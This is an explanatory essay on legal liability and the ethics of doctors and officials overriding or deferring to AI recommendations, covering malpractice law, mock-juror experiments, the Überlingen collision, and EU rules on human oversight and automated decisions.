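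The UKJT says that an NHS trust in England also remains responsible for careless diagnosis when it uses someone else's tool, because it has a non-delegable duty to its patients. The trust can try to recover the money from the developer afterwards. According to Mandagere, a developer may owe patients a duty of its own if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. In Pinsent Masons' summary of the UKJT statement, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input.

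### The analysis of 2019 and the courts since

In an influential 2019 *JAMA* analysis of physicians' liability, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether it is right, and whether the physician follows it. The patient is harmed in four of them.

| AI recommends | AI is | Physician | Liability for the harm, on the 2019 analysis |
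|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects it | No |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Yes |

In this analysis, the AI has no effect on liability. The physician is liable only for a departure from standard care that causes harm. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the legally safest use of AI was to confirm what physicians would have done anyway, which loses most of the benefit of a system that makes better decisions than they do. They also expected the law to change if using AI became part of standard care.

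It is hard to tell how far that has happened, because courts have decided so few cases. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) notes that England has no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI, so doctors don't yet know what standard they have to meet. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that experts also see few established US precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology.

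A contract can settle whether a developer is liable before anyone examines the software. In an Alabama wrongful death suit involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The outcome doesn't establish that the doctors were negligent, but it gives developers a reason to call every product advisory, even one that makes the decision in practice.

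The 2019 table therefore still describes the law reasonably well where AI hasn't become part of standard practice. It fits a bleed detector less well, because a flag isn't a treatment that can be standard or non-standard. Looking carefully at the flag may now be part of reading the scan competently.

### What mock jurors decided

Juries decide many US malpractice trials, so researchers have asked potential jurors about hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a physician chose a drug dose that harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice.

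When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended non-standard care, they judged physicians who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose no more favourably than those who accepted it. This differs from the 2019 analysis, in which standard care always protects the physician. Lay people seem to treat both usual practice and the AI's advice as evidence of what was reasonable.

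The experiment Brown University described, by Bernstein and colleagues, had 1,334 participants and appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. When only the radiologist had missed the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, compared with half when the AI had missed it too. In a second case, about a fatal lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, more than when it had missed it. Axios reported these figures from the same experiment in November 2026.

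Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. One measure they saw was the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false. This information is clearly relevant to the Hand formula, and a court should want it. But it wouldn't help every defendant, because the same override would presumably look worse if the detector's flags were right 95% of the time.

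In an experiment with 282 mock jurors, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the double reading cut the share who ruled against the radiologist from about 75% to 53%. With samples this small, the real difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points. Jurors may see the single reading as passive deference to the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. That explanation is odd, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding. Perhaps jurors thought that two readings were more careful than one. The experiment could have tested this by including a second reading without AI. Nobody knows whether the double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed, as AJMC (2026) points out.

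Johns Hopkins researchers whom Bettelheim quotes found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, the health systems that adopted the technology, or regulators. The researchers think people overestimate how much control a physician has over the tool.

These studies are decent evidence about first impressions. They can't show how real trials end, for several reasons:

- In a real malpractice trial, experts for both sides normally explain what a competent radiologist would have done, and lawyers cross-examine them. Jurors then discuss the case before they vote. Someone who reads a summary online does neither.
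- Parties settle most claims, and judges throw others out. In England, a judge nearly always decides a clinical negligence case without a jury.
- The patient is always injured, and in the disagreement cases the AI is always right. Participants never see the many patients for whom the radiologist was right to dismiss a flag.
- A percentage of verdicts isn't a percentage of overrides. If one override in 1,000 led to a trial, a 23-point rise in losses would mean 23 more lost trials per 100,000 overrides.

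The studies also cannot establish the standard of care. If three-quarters of lay people blame a radiologist for a choice most competent radiologists would have made, that is a reason to explain radiology better in court. Such blame could still affect settlements, because a lawyer who expects a hostile jury will advise the radiologist's insurer to pay.

### Who should pay

On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association's (AMA) House of Delegates decided to seek laws shielding physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants to protect physicians who use a tool as intended if it injures a patient. Under its proposal, vendors would be liable for defective products, and hospitals or insurers would be liable for harmful errors by tools they required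 physicians to use. Developers would have to carry liability insurance and publish performance data.

Publishing performance data seems a clear improvement, since neither a physician nor a court can judge an override properly without it. A liability shield for physicians who decline a recommendation is harder to defend. It is reasonable for a physician who looked at the scan and had a reason to disagree, but that physician already has a good defence. If the shield also covered a physician who dismissed the flag without looking, it would take away a claim from the patient who most deserves one.

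In October, the AMA published a framework that ties accountability to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). This is a better principle than a blanket shield. It would make a radiologist answer for ignoring a visible bleed, a hospital for setting a pace that leaves no time to look, and a developer for hiding a known weakness. The AMA also objects to contract terms that shift a vendor's losses onto others (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

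Phillips quotes a warning from Medical Protection, which supports and defends doctors in Britain, that clinicians could face allegations of negligence if they reject a correct output and become a "liability sink" if they follow a wrong one. The worry about allegations is fair, but the warning overstates the legal risk, because under *Bolam* a doctor can follow or reject a recommendation and be wrong without being negligent.

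One proposed remedy is to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that a patient could claim for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. At present, the Act may cover a scanner with built-in AI but probably not a chatbot. The Law Commission plans to review this, and the EU has already included software in its new product liability rules. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance on AI, according to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026).

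The UKJT, by contrast, concluded that existing English law can resolve most disputes without a new liability regime. It has a point about flexibility, since a court in a negligence case can examine the doctor, the hospital and the developer together. But that doesn't help a patient when all three were careful. Product liability would help only in part, because a detector with a disclosed miss rate of one bleed in ten isn't obviously defective when it misses one. If the aim is to compensate everyone AI injures, a no-fault fund would do it more directly.

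People also disagree about what liability is for. If it exists to prevent accidents, it should fall on whoever can prevent them at the lowest cost, which for a software flaw is usually the developer. If it exists to give injured people redress from those who wronged them, moving claims to vendors has a drawback. Selbst objects that this would let professionals disclaim their duties by "buying a fancier computer". His objection is stronger against the AMA's shield than against product liability in general, because product liability can leave a patient with claims against both the doctor and the developer.

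Few countries have settled when overriding or ignoring an AI system counts as negligence. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a November 2025 World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in its European region reported liability standards for AI errors.

### Überlingen and the duty to follow

In aviation, regulators have gone further and told people to follow a machine over a human. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller, while the cargo crew followed TCAS. Both planes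 descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The German investigators found that the rules on such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Russian crew's choice was less clearly wrong than it looks now. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS command to climb. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization explicitly required pilots to follow the TCAS command even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide, including managers responsible for how it ran the night shift.

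It is tempting to conclude that doctors should also have to follow a system with a good enough record. But accuracy was only part of what made the rule for pilots defensible:

| Condition | Collision avoidance | Bleed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else relies on compliance | The two systems coordinate, so each crew needs the other to obey | Other patients' safety doesn't depend on whether the radiologist agrees |
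| The system has better information | It updates about once a second, faster than the controller's radar | The radiologist sees the same scan and may know more about the patient |
| Checking takes too long | The crew has a few seconds | A colleague can often look within minutes |
| A false command usually does little harm | The plane climbs or descends briefly | A patient with a clot may go without a drug that prevents disability |
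| The rule names its exceptions | Warnings of a stall or of nearby ground take priority | Hospitals have no comparable shared list |
| Everyone trains for the same rule | Controllers stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a TCAS command | Practice differs between hospitals and products |

The first condition matters most. A pilot who departs from the command, even after reasoning well, can cause a crash because the other crew complied. The case for a strict duty to follow the system is much weaker in radiology, because one radiologist's independent judgment doesn't make another's compliance dangerous.

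A hospital could still adopt a narrower rule for the case in the jury story. If the system flags bleeding, a second clinician must check the scan and answer within, say, five minutes, before anyone gives a clot-dissolving drug. Ignoring the rule would be hard to defend in court, but a radiologist who followed it would have a good defence for overriding the flag if the colleague also saw no bleed.

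## Whether refusing a better recommendation is morally irresponsible

A court may clear a doctor who overrode a correct AI recommendation, because other competent doctors would have done the same. The patient can still ask why the doctor trusted their own judgement over a system that makes fewer mistakes. The outcome doesn't settle that moral question. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning of a possible bleed without looking at the scan has acted irresponsibly, even if there is no bleed.

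The argument against refusing has four premises:

1. On cases of this kind, the system errs less often than the person.
2. The person can't reliably tell which cases are exceptions.
3. The errors that somebody has measured are the ones that matter.
4. A person who acts for others must choose the procedure expected to harm them least.

Therefore, refusing the system's recommendation is irresponsible. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one premise. A hospital could check the first two premises against its own records, but no record can establish the premise about what a doctor owes a patient.

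### The case for deferring

*Epistemic Deference to AI* takes the track-record argument from philosophers' long-running debate about when to defer to human experts and applies it to AI systems. According to this argument, if an adviser is right more often than you are, you should replace your own reasons with the adviser's verdict, because weighing the two will sometimes lead you away from the better answer. The paper calls the resulting view "AI Preemptionism" and rejects it, but the track-record argument is still the best support for deferring.

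The argument for deferring to a more accurate program works well for yes-or-no answers when the person can't tell good overrides from bad ones, but less well for numbers. Suppose a program predicts how long patients will stay in hospital with a typical error of two days, and a nurse does so with a typical error of three. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, an average that gives the program 9/13 of the weight and the nurse 4/13 has a typical error of about 1.7 days. The less accurate person can therefore still improve the prediction, although a hospital could combine the two estimates by formula without letting the nurse overrule the program.

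Defenders of deference also argue that an algorithm should be judged against the human process it would replace, not against perfection. Coglianese and Lai (2022) make this case for public agencies in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*. People tire, forget and favour evidence that confirms what they already believe. Their *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) points out that the results of US disability claims differ markedly from one official to another. Delay also does harm, and *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), their short summary of the argument in The Regulatory Review, cites a US tax agency estimate of a backlog of up to 35 million returns.

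High stakes seem to strengthen the case for following a better recommendation, because each avoidable error does more damage. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers in Europe and the United States insist most on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well there. High stakes are a good reason to demand stronger evidence of accuracy, but once a hospital has that evidence, they are also a reason to use the system.

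Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the appeal to human failings the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. But their warning is too general to help a radiologist decide what to do with a particular flag. For that, we have to find out which premise fails.

### Changed conditions and untested groups

A system's record covers only the kinds of patients and equipment it was tested on. Suppose a hospital's detector is right on 95% of scans and its radiologists on 85%. One scan in 20 shows a metal clip from earlier brain surgery, and the detector is right on only 60% of those. It is right on about 97% of the others, so the weakness is not visible in the overall figure. If the radiologists are right on 85% of the scans with clips, the hospital should use their reading for those patients and the detector's for everyone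 else. It would get about 12 more scans right in every 1,000 than by using the detector alone.

A system can also get worse when conditions change. Coglianese and Lai give the example of an economic forecasting algorithm that works in ordinary times and fails in a pandemic. They add that human judgement also becomes unreliable in unusual circumstances, so the system only has to perform better than the people would.

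That is a fair reply to someone who refuses a system only because conditions have changed. But it doesn't justify calling the refusal irresponsible when nobody has tested either the system or the staff on patients like this one. Without that evidence, nobody can say whether relying on the system or on the radiologist is expected to do more harm. The hospital shouldn't be able to use this excuse indefinitely, though. If it has treated 300 patients with clips and never checked how the detector performed on them, the lack of evidence is its own fault.

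*Epistemic Deference to AI* concludes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. Its standard requires sustained accuracy in a defined field, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice when they shouldn't defer. This seems too strict as a test of whether to use a system at all, because a system that falls short of it may still be better than an exhausted doctor.

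### Evidence that the system is wrong

In philosophy, a defeater is evidence that removes or weakens a reason for belief. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to distrust the source. If a system classifies a lung nodule as benign, the patient's long history of smoking is a rebutting defeater, and a notice that the software has been mixing up patients' scans is an undercutting one.

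*Epistemic Deference to AI* lists four reasons for a user to withhold or reconsider deference. The examples here are invented:

| Reason | Example with a bleed detector |
|---|---|
| The case is outside the field in which somebody validated the system | The developer tested it on adults, and the patient is a child |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | It has missed the last four bleeds near the base of the skull |
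| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A second detector with an equally good record finds no bleed |
| The user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider | The patient has just had an injection of dye that can look like blood on a scan |

If none of these applies, the user defers. The paper presents this as an alternative to letting the system's verdict replace the user's reasons, but when there is no defeater, the user should defer on either view.

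The last reason in the table needs a stricter test, because almost anyone who disagrees can think of something the system may not have considered. The dye is a strong reason because another doctor can confirm that it was injected, and because it explains why the flag would appear without a bleed. It resembles the broken leg in Meehl's example. "She doesn't look like someone with a bleed" is a much weaker reason.

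The user also needs to know what information the system had. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist who sees that a supposedly benign nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily. The edges are in the image, so the system may already have given them the right weight. If it had no access to the patient's history, the smoking is new information. A radiologist who doesn't know which data the system used can't tell whether these facts add anything to its assessment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* warns that users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already taken their reasons into account.

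A doctor or judge who overrides a recommendation should have to say what kind of reason they have, because people can recognise some kinds of exception but not others. A judge who notices that a risk score belongs to another defendant with the same name doesn't need any talent for prediction. Defenders of deference can object that people see exceptions too often, and this is a strong objection to overrides based on vague impressions. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score, even though they had information it lacked.

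### What the target leaves out

A system can be very accurate about something other than what the patient cares about most. In 1981 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 37 healthy volunteers to imagine having cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered better survival but meant losing their normal voice, while radiation would preserve it. About 20% would have chosen radiation. A system that recommended whatever maximised survival would have recommended surgery to all 37, and every recommendation would have been correct if judged by survival alone.

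Better predictions would not solve this problem. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a model can estimate a health outcome but can't determine what it will mean to become the person who lives with it. Ji also points out that AI systems help define what a decision is about before anybody makes it, for example by using predicted cost to measure need. The hospital algorithm that favoured white patients over equally ill Black patients measured need this way.

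The natural reply is to improve the target. In 2019, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall suggested something similar after examining IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments. She worried that fixed, hidden value judgements would bring back paternalistic medicine, and wanted systems that could adapt to each patient's values. A system could ask patients how much survival they would give up to keep their voice, then use their answers to rank the treatments.

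This reply is convincing for many medical choices. It also weakens some refusals. If a doctor rejects the recommendation because "my patient wouldn't want surgery" but hasn't asked the patient, the doctor is only making another prediction.

Public decisions are harder because the people affected want different things. Coglianese and Lai note that a machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise goal. An agency that wants its decisions to be accurate and fair must define fairness and decide how much accuracy to give up for it. Writing this down can help, since critics can then dispute the number. But a precise number is no better than a vague goal if a contractor picked it and nobody with authority approved it.

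### A duty to exercise judgement

Jovchevski and colleagues think that when somebody's life or basic interests are at stake, the person making the decision must exercise moral judgement, and that choosing the most accurate procedure isn't enough. They draw on the debate over autonomous weapons, whose critics say that a machine can't recognise the worth of a human life, so letting it decide whom to kill fails to respect the victims.

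The duty requires people to justify a decision by first-order reasons, facts that bear on the case itself. The nodule's spiky edges are a first-order reason to investigate further. The system's good record is a second-order reason, because it concerns how far to trust the source. On this account, a radiologist who sees the edges but sends the patient home just because the system is usually right has failed in the duty. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that they can't check or would take too long to check.

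A defender of relying on the system would say that its reliability is a good reason to give a patient. A doctor who says "It misses half as many cancers as I do, and nothing on your scan gives me a good reason to think it's wrong" is addressing the patient's safety. Doctors already trust blood tests without repeating the chemistry. On this view, doctors must judge when to rely on the system but needn't make a fresh diagnosis every time. That seems right, but it doesn't excuse a radiologist who noticed the edges and can't explain why they don't matter.

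Jovchevski and colleagues also think a mistake made through deference is morally more troubling than the same mistake made by a system with explicit authority to decide. The patient's injury is the same either way, but if the hospital promised that a doctor would decide and the doctor merely signed, the hospital has also misled the patient. The hospital could correct this by telling patients who or what actually decides, without anyone overriding a recommendation.

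Their further argument, that this kind of deference can undermine the operator's own autonomy, matters less here. Losing autonomy may give radiologists a good reason to dislike their jobs, but a patient shouldn't have to accept a less accurate diagnosis to preserve a radiologist's autonomy.

The duty rules out deferring to protect oneself, which is a common motive. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. They also describe US physicians who fear being labelled as overprescribers if they depart from NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing. The argument for deferring rests on harm to the people affected, so it doesn't support a judge who follows a score they distrust in order to stay out of trouble.

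### Reasons owed to the person affected

People who lose a benefit usually want to know why, and knowing that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't explain the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to use generative AI in unemployment benefit appeals to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The tool analyses the transcript and documents and recommends a result. A human referee signs the decision if they agree with it. If they disagree, they revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy.

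The claimant will presumably get a page of reasons either way, but a referee who has had five minutes to review the case may not know whether those reasons fit the evidence. A referee who doesn't know should refuse to sign, even if the system usually reaches the right result, because by signing, the referee tells the claimant that a person has considered the case.

Coglianese and Lai reply that officials can't fully explain their own thinking either. They expect US courts to accept a general explanation of how an algorithm works and what data it uses. They may be right about the courts, but such an explanation is of little use to a claimant. If the agency counted a payment from March twice, the claimant can't learn that from a description of the algorithm's design, and so can't correct the mistake.

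Reasons matter less in other settings. *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese's review in The Regulatory Review of work by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, notes that officials already make many important decisions, such as police stops in the street, without giving reasons. Those examples might equally show that the police should explain themselves more often. A patient with a suspected bleed has a better reason to accept an unexplained flag, because the patient and the hospital both want the right diagnosis and another scan can often check it.

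### A right to a human decision

Some people think that accuracy can never justify a machine's decision about a person. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to have a human review an AI decision, a right to opt out in advance, and a rule that excludes machines from certain decisions. The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed some such right.

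Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four justifications and finds that none supports the right in general:

- **Accuracy.** People may catch errors that machines miss, but machines often make fewer errors overall.
- **Participation.** People want to be heard and to offer reasons, but a hurried official may hardly listen.
- **Individual treatment.** Machines may give poorly reasoned decisions that treat people as members of a group, but human decisions can have the same faults.
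- **Effects on society.** Automated decisions may shift power in harmful ways, but Huq doesn't think this justifies a general right to a human decision.

Huq also questions whether a human decision is always more dignified. Somebody applying for welfare may find it humiliating to have a stranger examine their failings, and the stranger may dislike them. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality. He still wouldn't use machines for morally charged judgements, or for decisions about things that can't be measured, even indirectly.

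One of Huq's own examples shows why human decisions remain attractive. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that Taylor needed a better check, which is true, but until one existed she also needed somebody to correct the mistake.

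Even if the right exists, it belongs to the person affected. A patient who knows the detector is more accurate may still ask for a radiologist to decide, and a radiologist who agrees to do so isn't irresponsible. But a radiologist who dislikes the detector can't invoke the right on behalf of a patient who would rather have the more accurate diagnosis, and one patient can't waive accuracy for everyone else on a transplant list.

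### Danaher's objection to rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher objects to rule by algorithm even when the algorithms decide well. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in the procedures behind them. If officials rely on algorithms that nobody can follow, the public loses some of its ability to do either. His argument builds on the older objection that experts' superior knowledge doesn't by itself give them the authority to govern.

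A defender might answer that few people understand a tax code or take part in a benefits hearing, and that an agency can involve the public when it designs the system. Coglianese and Lai suggest advisory committees, outside reviews and public hearings on the main design choices. These steps could let people influence what the algorithm is for, perhaps more than they can influence a thousand separate officials, but wouldn't necessarily let them understand why the algorithm ranked one family above another.

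Danaher's objection is strong against a city that adopts an unexplained score to decide who gets housing. It has little force against software that detects bleeding, because finding blood on a scan isn't a way of governing the patient. It also gives little support to a housing official who quietly ignores the score, because the public didn't take part in that official's private ranking either and may know even less about it.

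### One deferral and a policy of deferring

A hospital may be wrong to let its radiologists defer to an AI system every time, even though a radiologist may be right to defer in individual cases. Each radiologist who forms an independent view also provides a check on the system, and the hospital loses that check if they all stop forming their own views.

In the earlier example, a system that was right 95% of the time and a person who was right 85% of the time disagreed on 185 of 1,000 cases. Suppose a hospital with the same accuracy rates replaces its scanners, and the system's accuracy falls to 80%. Disagreements rise to 290 per 1,000 cases, so the hospital can tell that something has changed even before anybody knows who is right. If the staff adopt the system's answers without judging the cases themselves, disagreements stay at zero and the hospital can't detect the change this way.

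Staff who defer to AI may also lose the skill to judge, although the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. *Epistemic Deference to AI* argues that staff who must watch for defeaters (reasons not to defer in a particular case) have to stay engaged and so keep their expertise. That is plausible if defeaters are common, but watching for one that turns up every six months may provide very little practice.

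This long-run argument is good, but it doesn't justify refusing a better recommendation today. A radiologist can record an independent reading and then follow the system, which preserves the check on the system without exposing the patient to the less accurate decision. If the hospital can't afford this for every scan, it could do it for a random sample.

### Shared mistakes and scattered mistakes

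A tired doctor in one hospital and a detector in another might miss the same kind of small bleed and do the same harm. The doctor's mistake probably stays in that hospital, whereas the detector will miss similar bleeds in every hospital that uses it.

The difference matters even if the detector makes fewer mistakes overall. Suppose 1,000 patients with bleeds go to 100 hospitals, and everyone whose bleed is missed seeks a second opinion at another hospital. People miss 10% of bleeds, independently of one another, while the detector misses 5%, always the same ones.

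| First reading | Second reading | Missed at first | Still missed after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Different person | 100 | 10 |
| Detector | Same detector | 50 | 50 |
| Detector | Person | 50 | 5 |

The detector halves the number of bleeds missed at first, but if every hospital relies on it alone, five times as many remain undetected after the second opinion. The patients it misses may also have something in common, such as an unusual skull shape, so their bleeds are missed wherever they go. Comparing hospitals won't reveal the problem, because they all agree.

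The example overstates how well the independent readers would do in practice. People also tend to miss the same difficult bleeds, few patients get a second opinion, and a second reading will add false alarms. Still, the general point holds outside medicine. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a mathematical model that firms can make worse hiring choices overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

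Coglianese and Lai point out that using one system everywhere makes errors easier to correct, because an agency can fix a single algorithm more easily than it can retrain many officials. One update could stop the detector from missing the same bleeds in all 100 hospitals. But somebody has to discover the misses first, and a person who reads scans independently is well placed to do so. The best arrangement in the table uses both the detector and a person, who can find bleeds the detector misses but cannot dismiss its flags.

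### A decisive fact, a hunch and a rejected aim

A doctor is about to follow an AI system's recommendation to give a patient penicillin when the patient's daughter mentions that he once nearly died from an allergic reaction to it. The allergy isn't in his medical record. Following the recommendation would be irresponsible, however reliable its past recommendations have been, because the system lacked a specific fact that makes the treatment dangerous. A doctor who isn't sure the daughter is right should still hold off if a safe alternative is available.

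Another doctor has only a hunch that the detector is wrong to flag a bleed, and a colleague who checks the scan agrees with the detector. Giving the clot-dissolving drug on that hunch would be irresponsible, unless the doctor has a record of being right about such hunches often enough to justify the risk. If the detector had found nothing and the doctor felt uneasy, asking a colleague to recheck the scan would still be sensible.

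An official who rejects the system's aim disagrees in a different way. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was good at finding dangerous water pipes. According to Huq, the city returned to human decisions under community pressure and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

If the aim was to replace as many dangerous pipes as possible with each month's digging, spreading the work evenly instead of using the tool was a bad decision. Suppose the city can dig at 1,000 homes this year, and would find 700 dangerous pipes with the tool but only 200 by spreading the work evenly. Without the tool, 500 more households keep their dangerous pipes for at least another year. But an official might think that every neighbourhood is entitled to have some of its pipes checked, especially if residents no longer trust the city's assurances. More evidence of the tool's accuracy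 wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the digging is for.

The official would still have to justify leaving those 500 households worse off. The city could, for instance, reserve 200 digs for neighbourhoods that the tool ranks low and use the tool for the other 800. An official who openly proposes this and lets the council decide is acting responsibly, even if the council would have been wiser to use the tool for all 1,000. It would be irresponsible to agree to the tool in public and then quietly move favoured streets up the list.

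## Human oversight that can refuse

A "reject" button provides only nominal oversight unless the reviewer has time to read the case, information from outside the system, enough skill to recognise a mistake, and the authority to change the result. Oversight is also nominal if reviewers are penalised for reasoned departures from the system's recommendations.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list by Sterz and colleagues. An effective overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which rules out someone exhausted or drunk) and the motivation to do the job properly. Penalties for overriding the AI also matter under these criteria, because a reviewer who expects a bad appraisal for every override has a good reason never to intervene, even with the power to do so.

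### Seventy-two seconds

Suppose a benefits agency gives one reviewer 400 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day. Reading a file properly takes six minutes, so even without breaks the reviewer can read only 80 and must sign the other 320 unread. If 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer picks the 80 files at random, they will include about four of the wrong ones. The reviewer will sign the other 16 or so without reading them, and all 400 will be recorded as reviewed by a person.

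More time would not be enough if the rest of the job stayed the same:

| What the reviewer needs | Nominal oversight | Effective oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 72 seconds per file | Six minutes for each file the reviewer has to judge |
| Independent information | A summary written by the software | The application and the claimant's letters |
| Skill | A short course on using the software | Experience of deciding such cases unaided |
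| Authority | Can ask the software to score the file again | Can grant the benefit |
| No penalty | Every override counts against a daily target | A manager asks whether the reason was sound |

Faas and colleagues set an even tighter schedule in a workshop, giving experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrate on borderline grades, or pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Picking easy and enjoyable answers may keep reviewers motivated, but it is a poor way to find errors.

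### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this list a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

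- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this.

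Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, though "support" could include time, and 72 seconds would be hard to defend as effective. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

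The AI Act places the duty about automation bias on the supplier, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but not the workload. They argue that the organisation should share the duty, and that a notice about automation bias isn't enough because the oversight has to be effective. A breach would be difficult to prove, because wrongly accepting one recommendation doesn't establish bias. A court would probably need an expert to examine the review conditions, such as how many seconds each decision took.

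Laux and Ruschemeier also warn about overcorrection. A supplier could comply by making its system sound less reliable than it is. Reviewers would then override more good recommendations, and some of the resulting harm would fall on the people affected.

Suppliers can also avoid these duties by classifying their own system as low-risk, for example because it only supports an assessment that a person has already made. But Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person wouldn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn the output.

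Most of these duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the duties start in August 2028.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents.

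An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

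In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. The German court that referred the case said banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

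The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is less clear how it applies to an agency that scores its own applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling broadly, arguing that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR, because a decision counts as automated if the system's output decisively shaped it.

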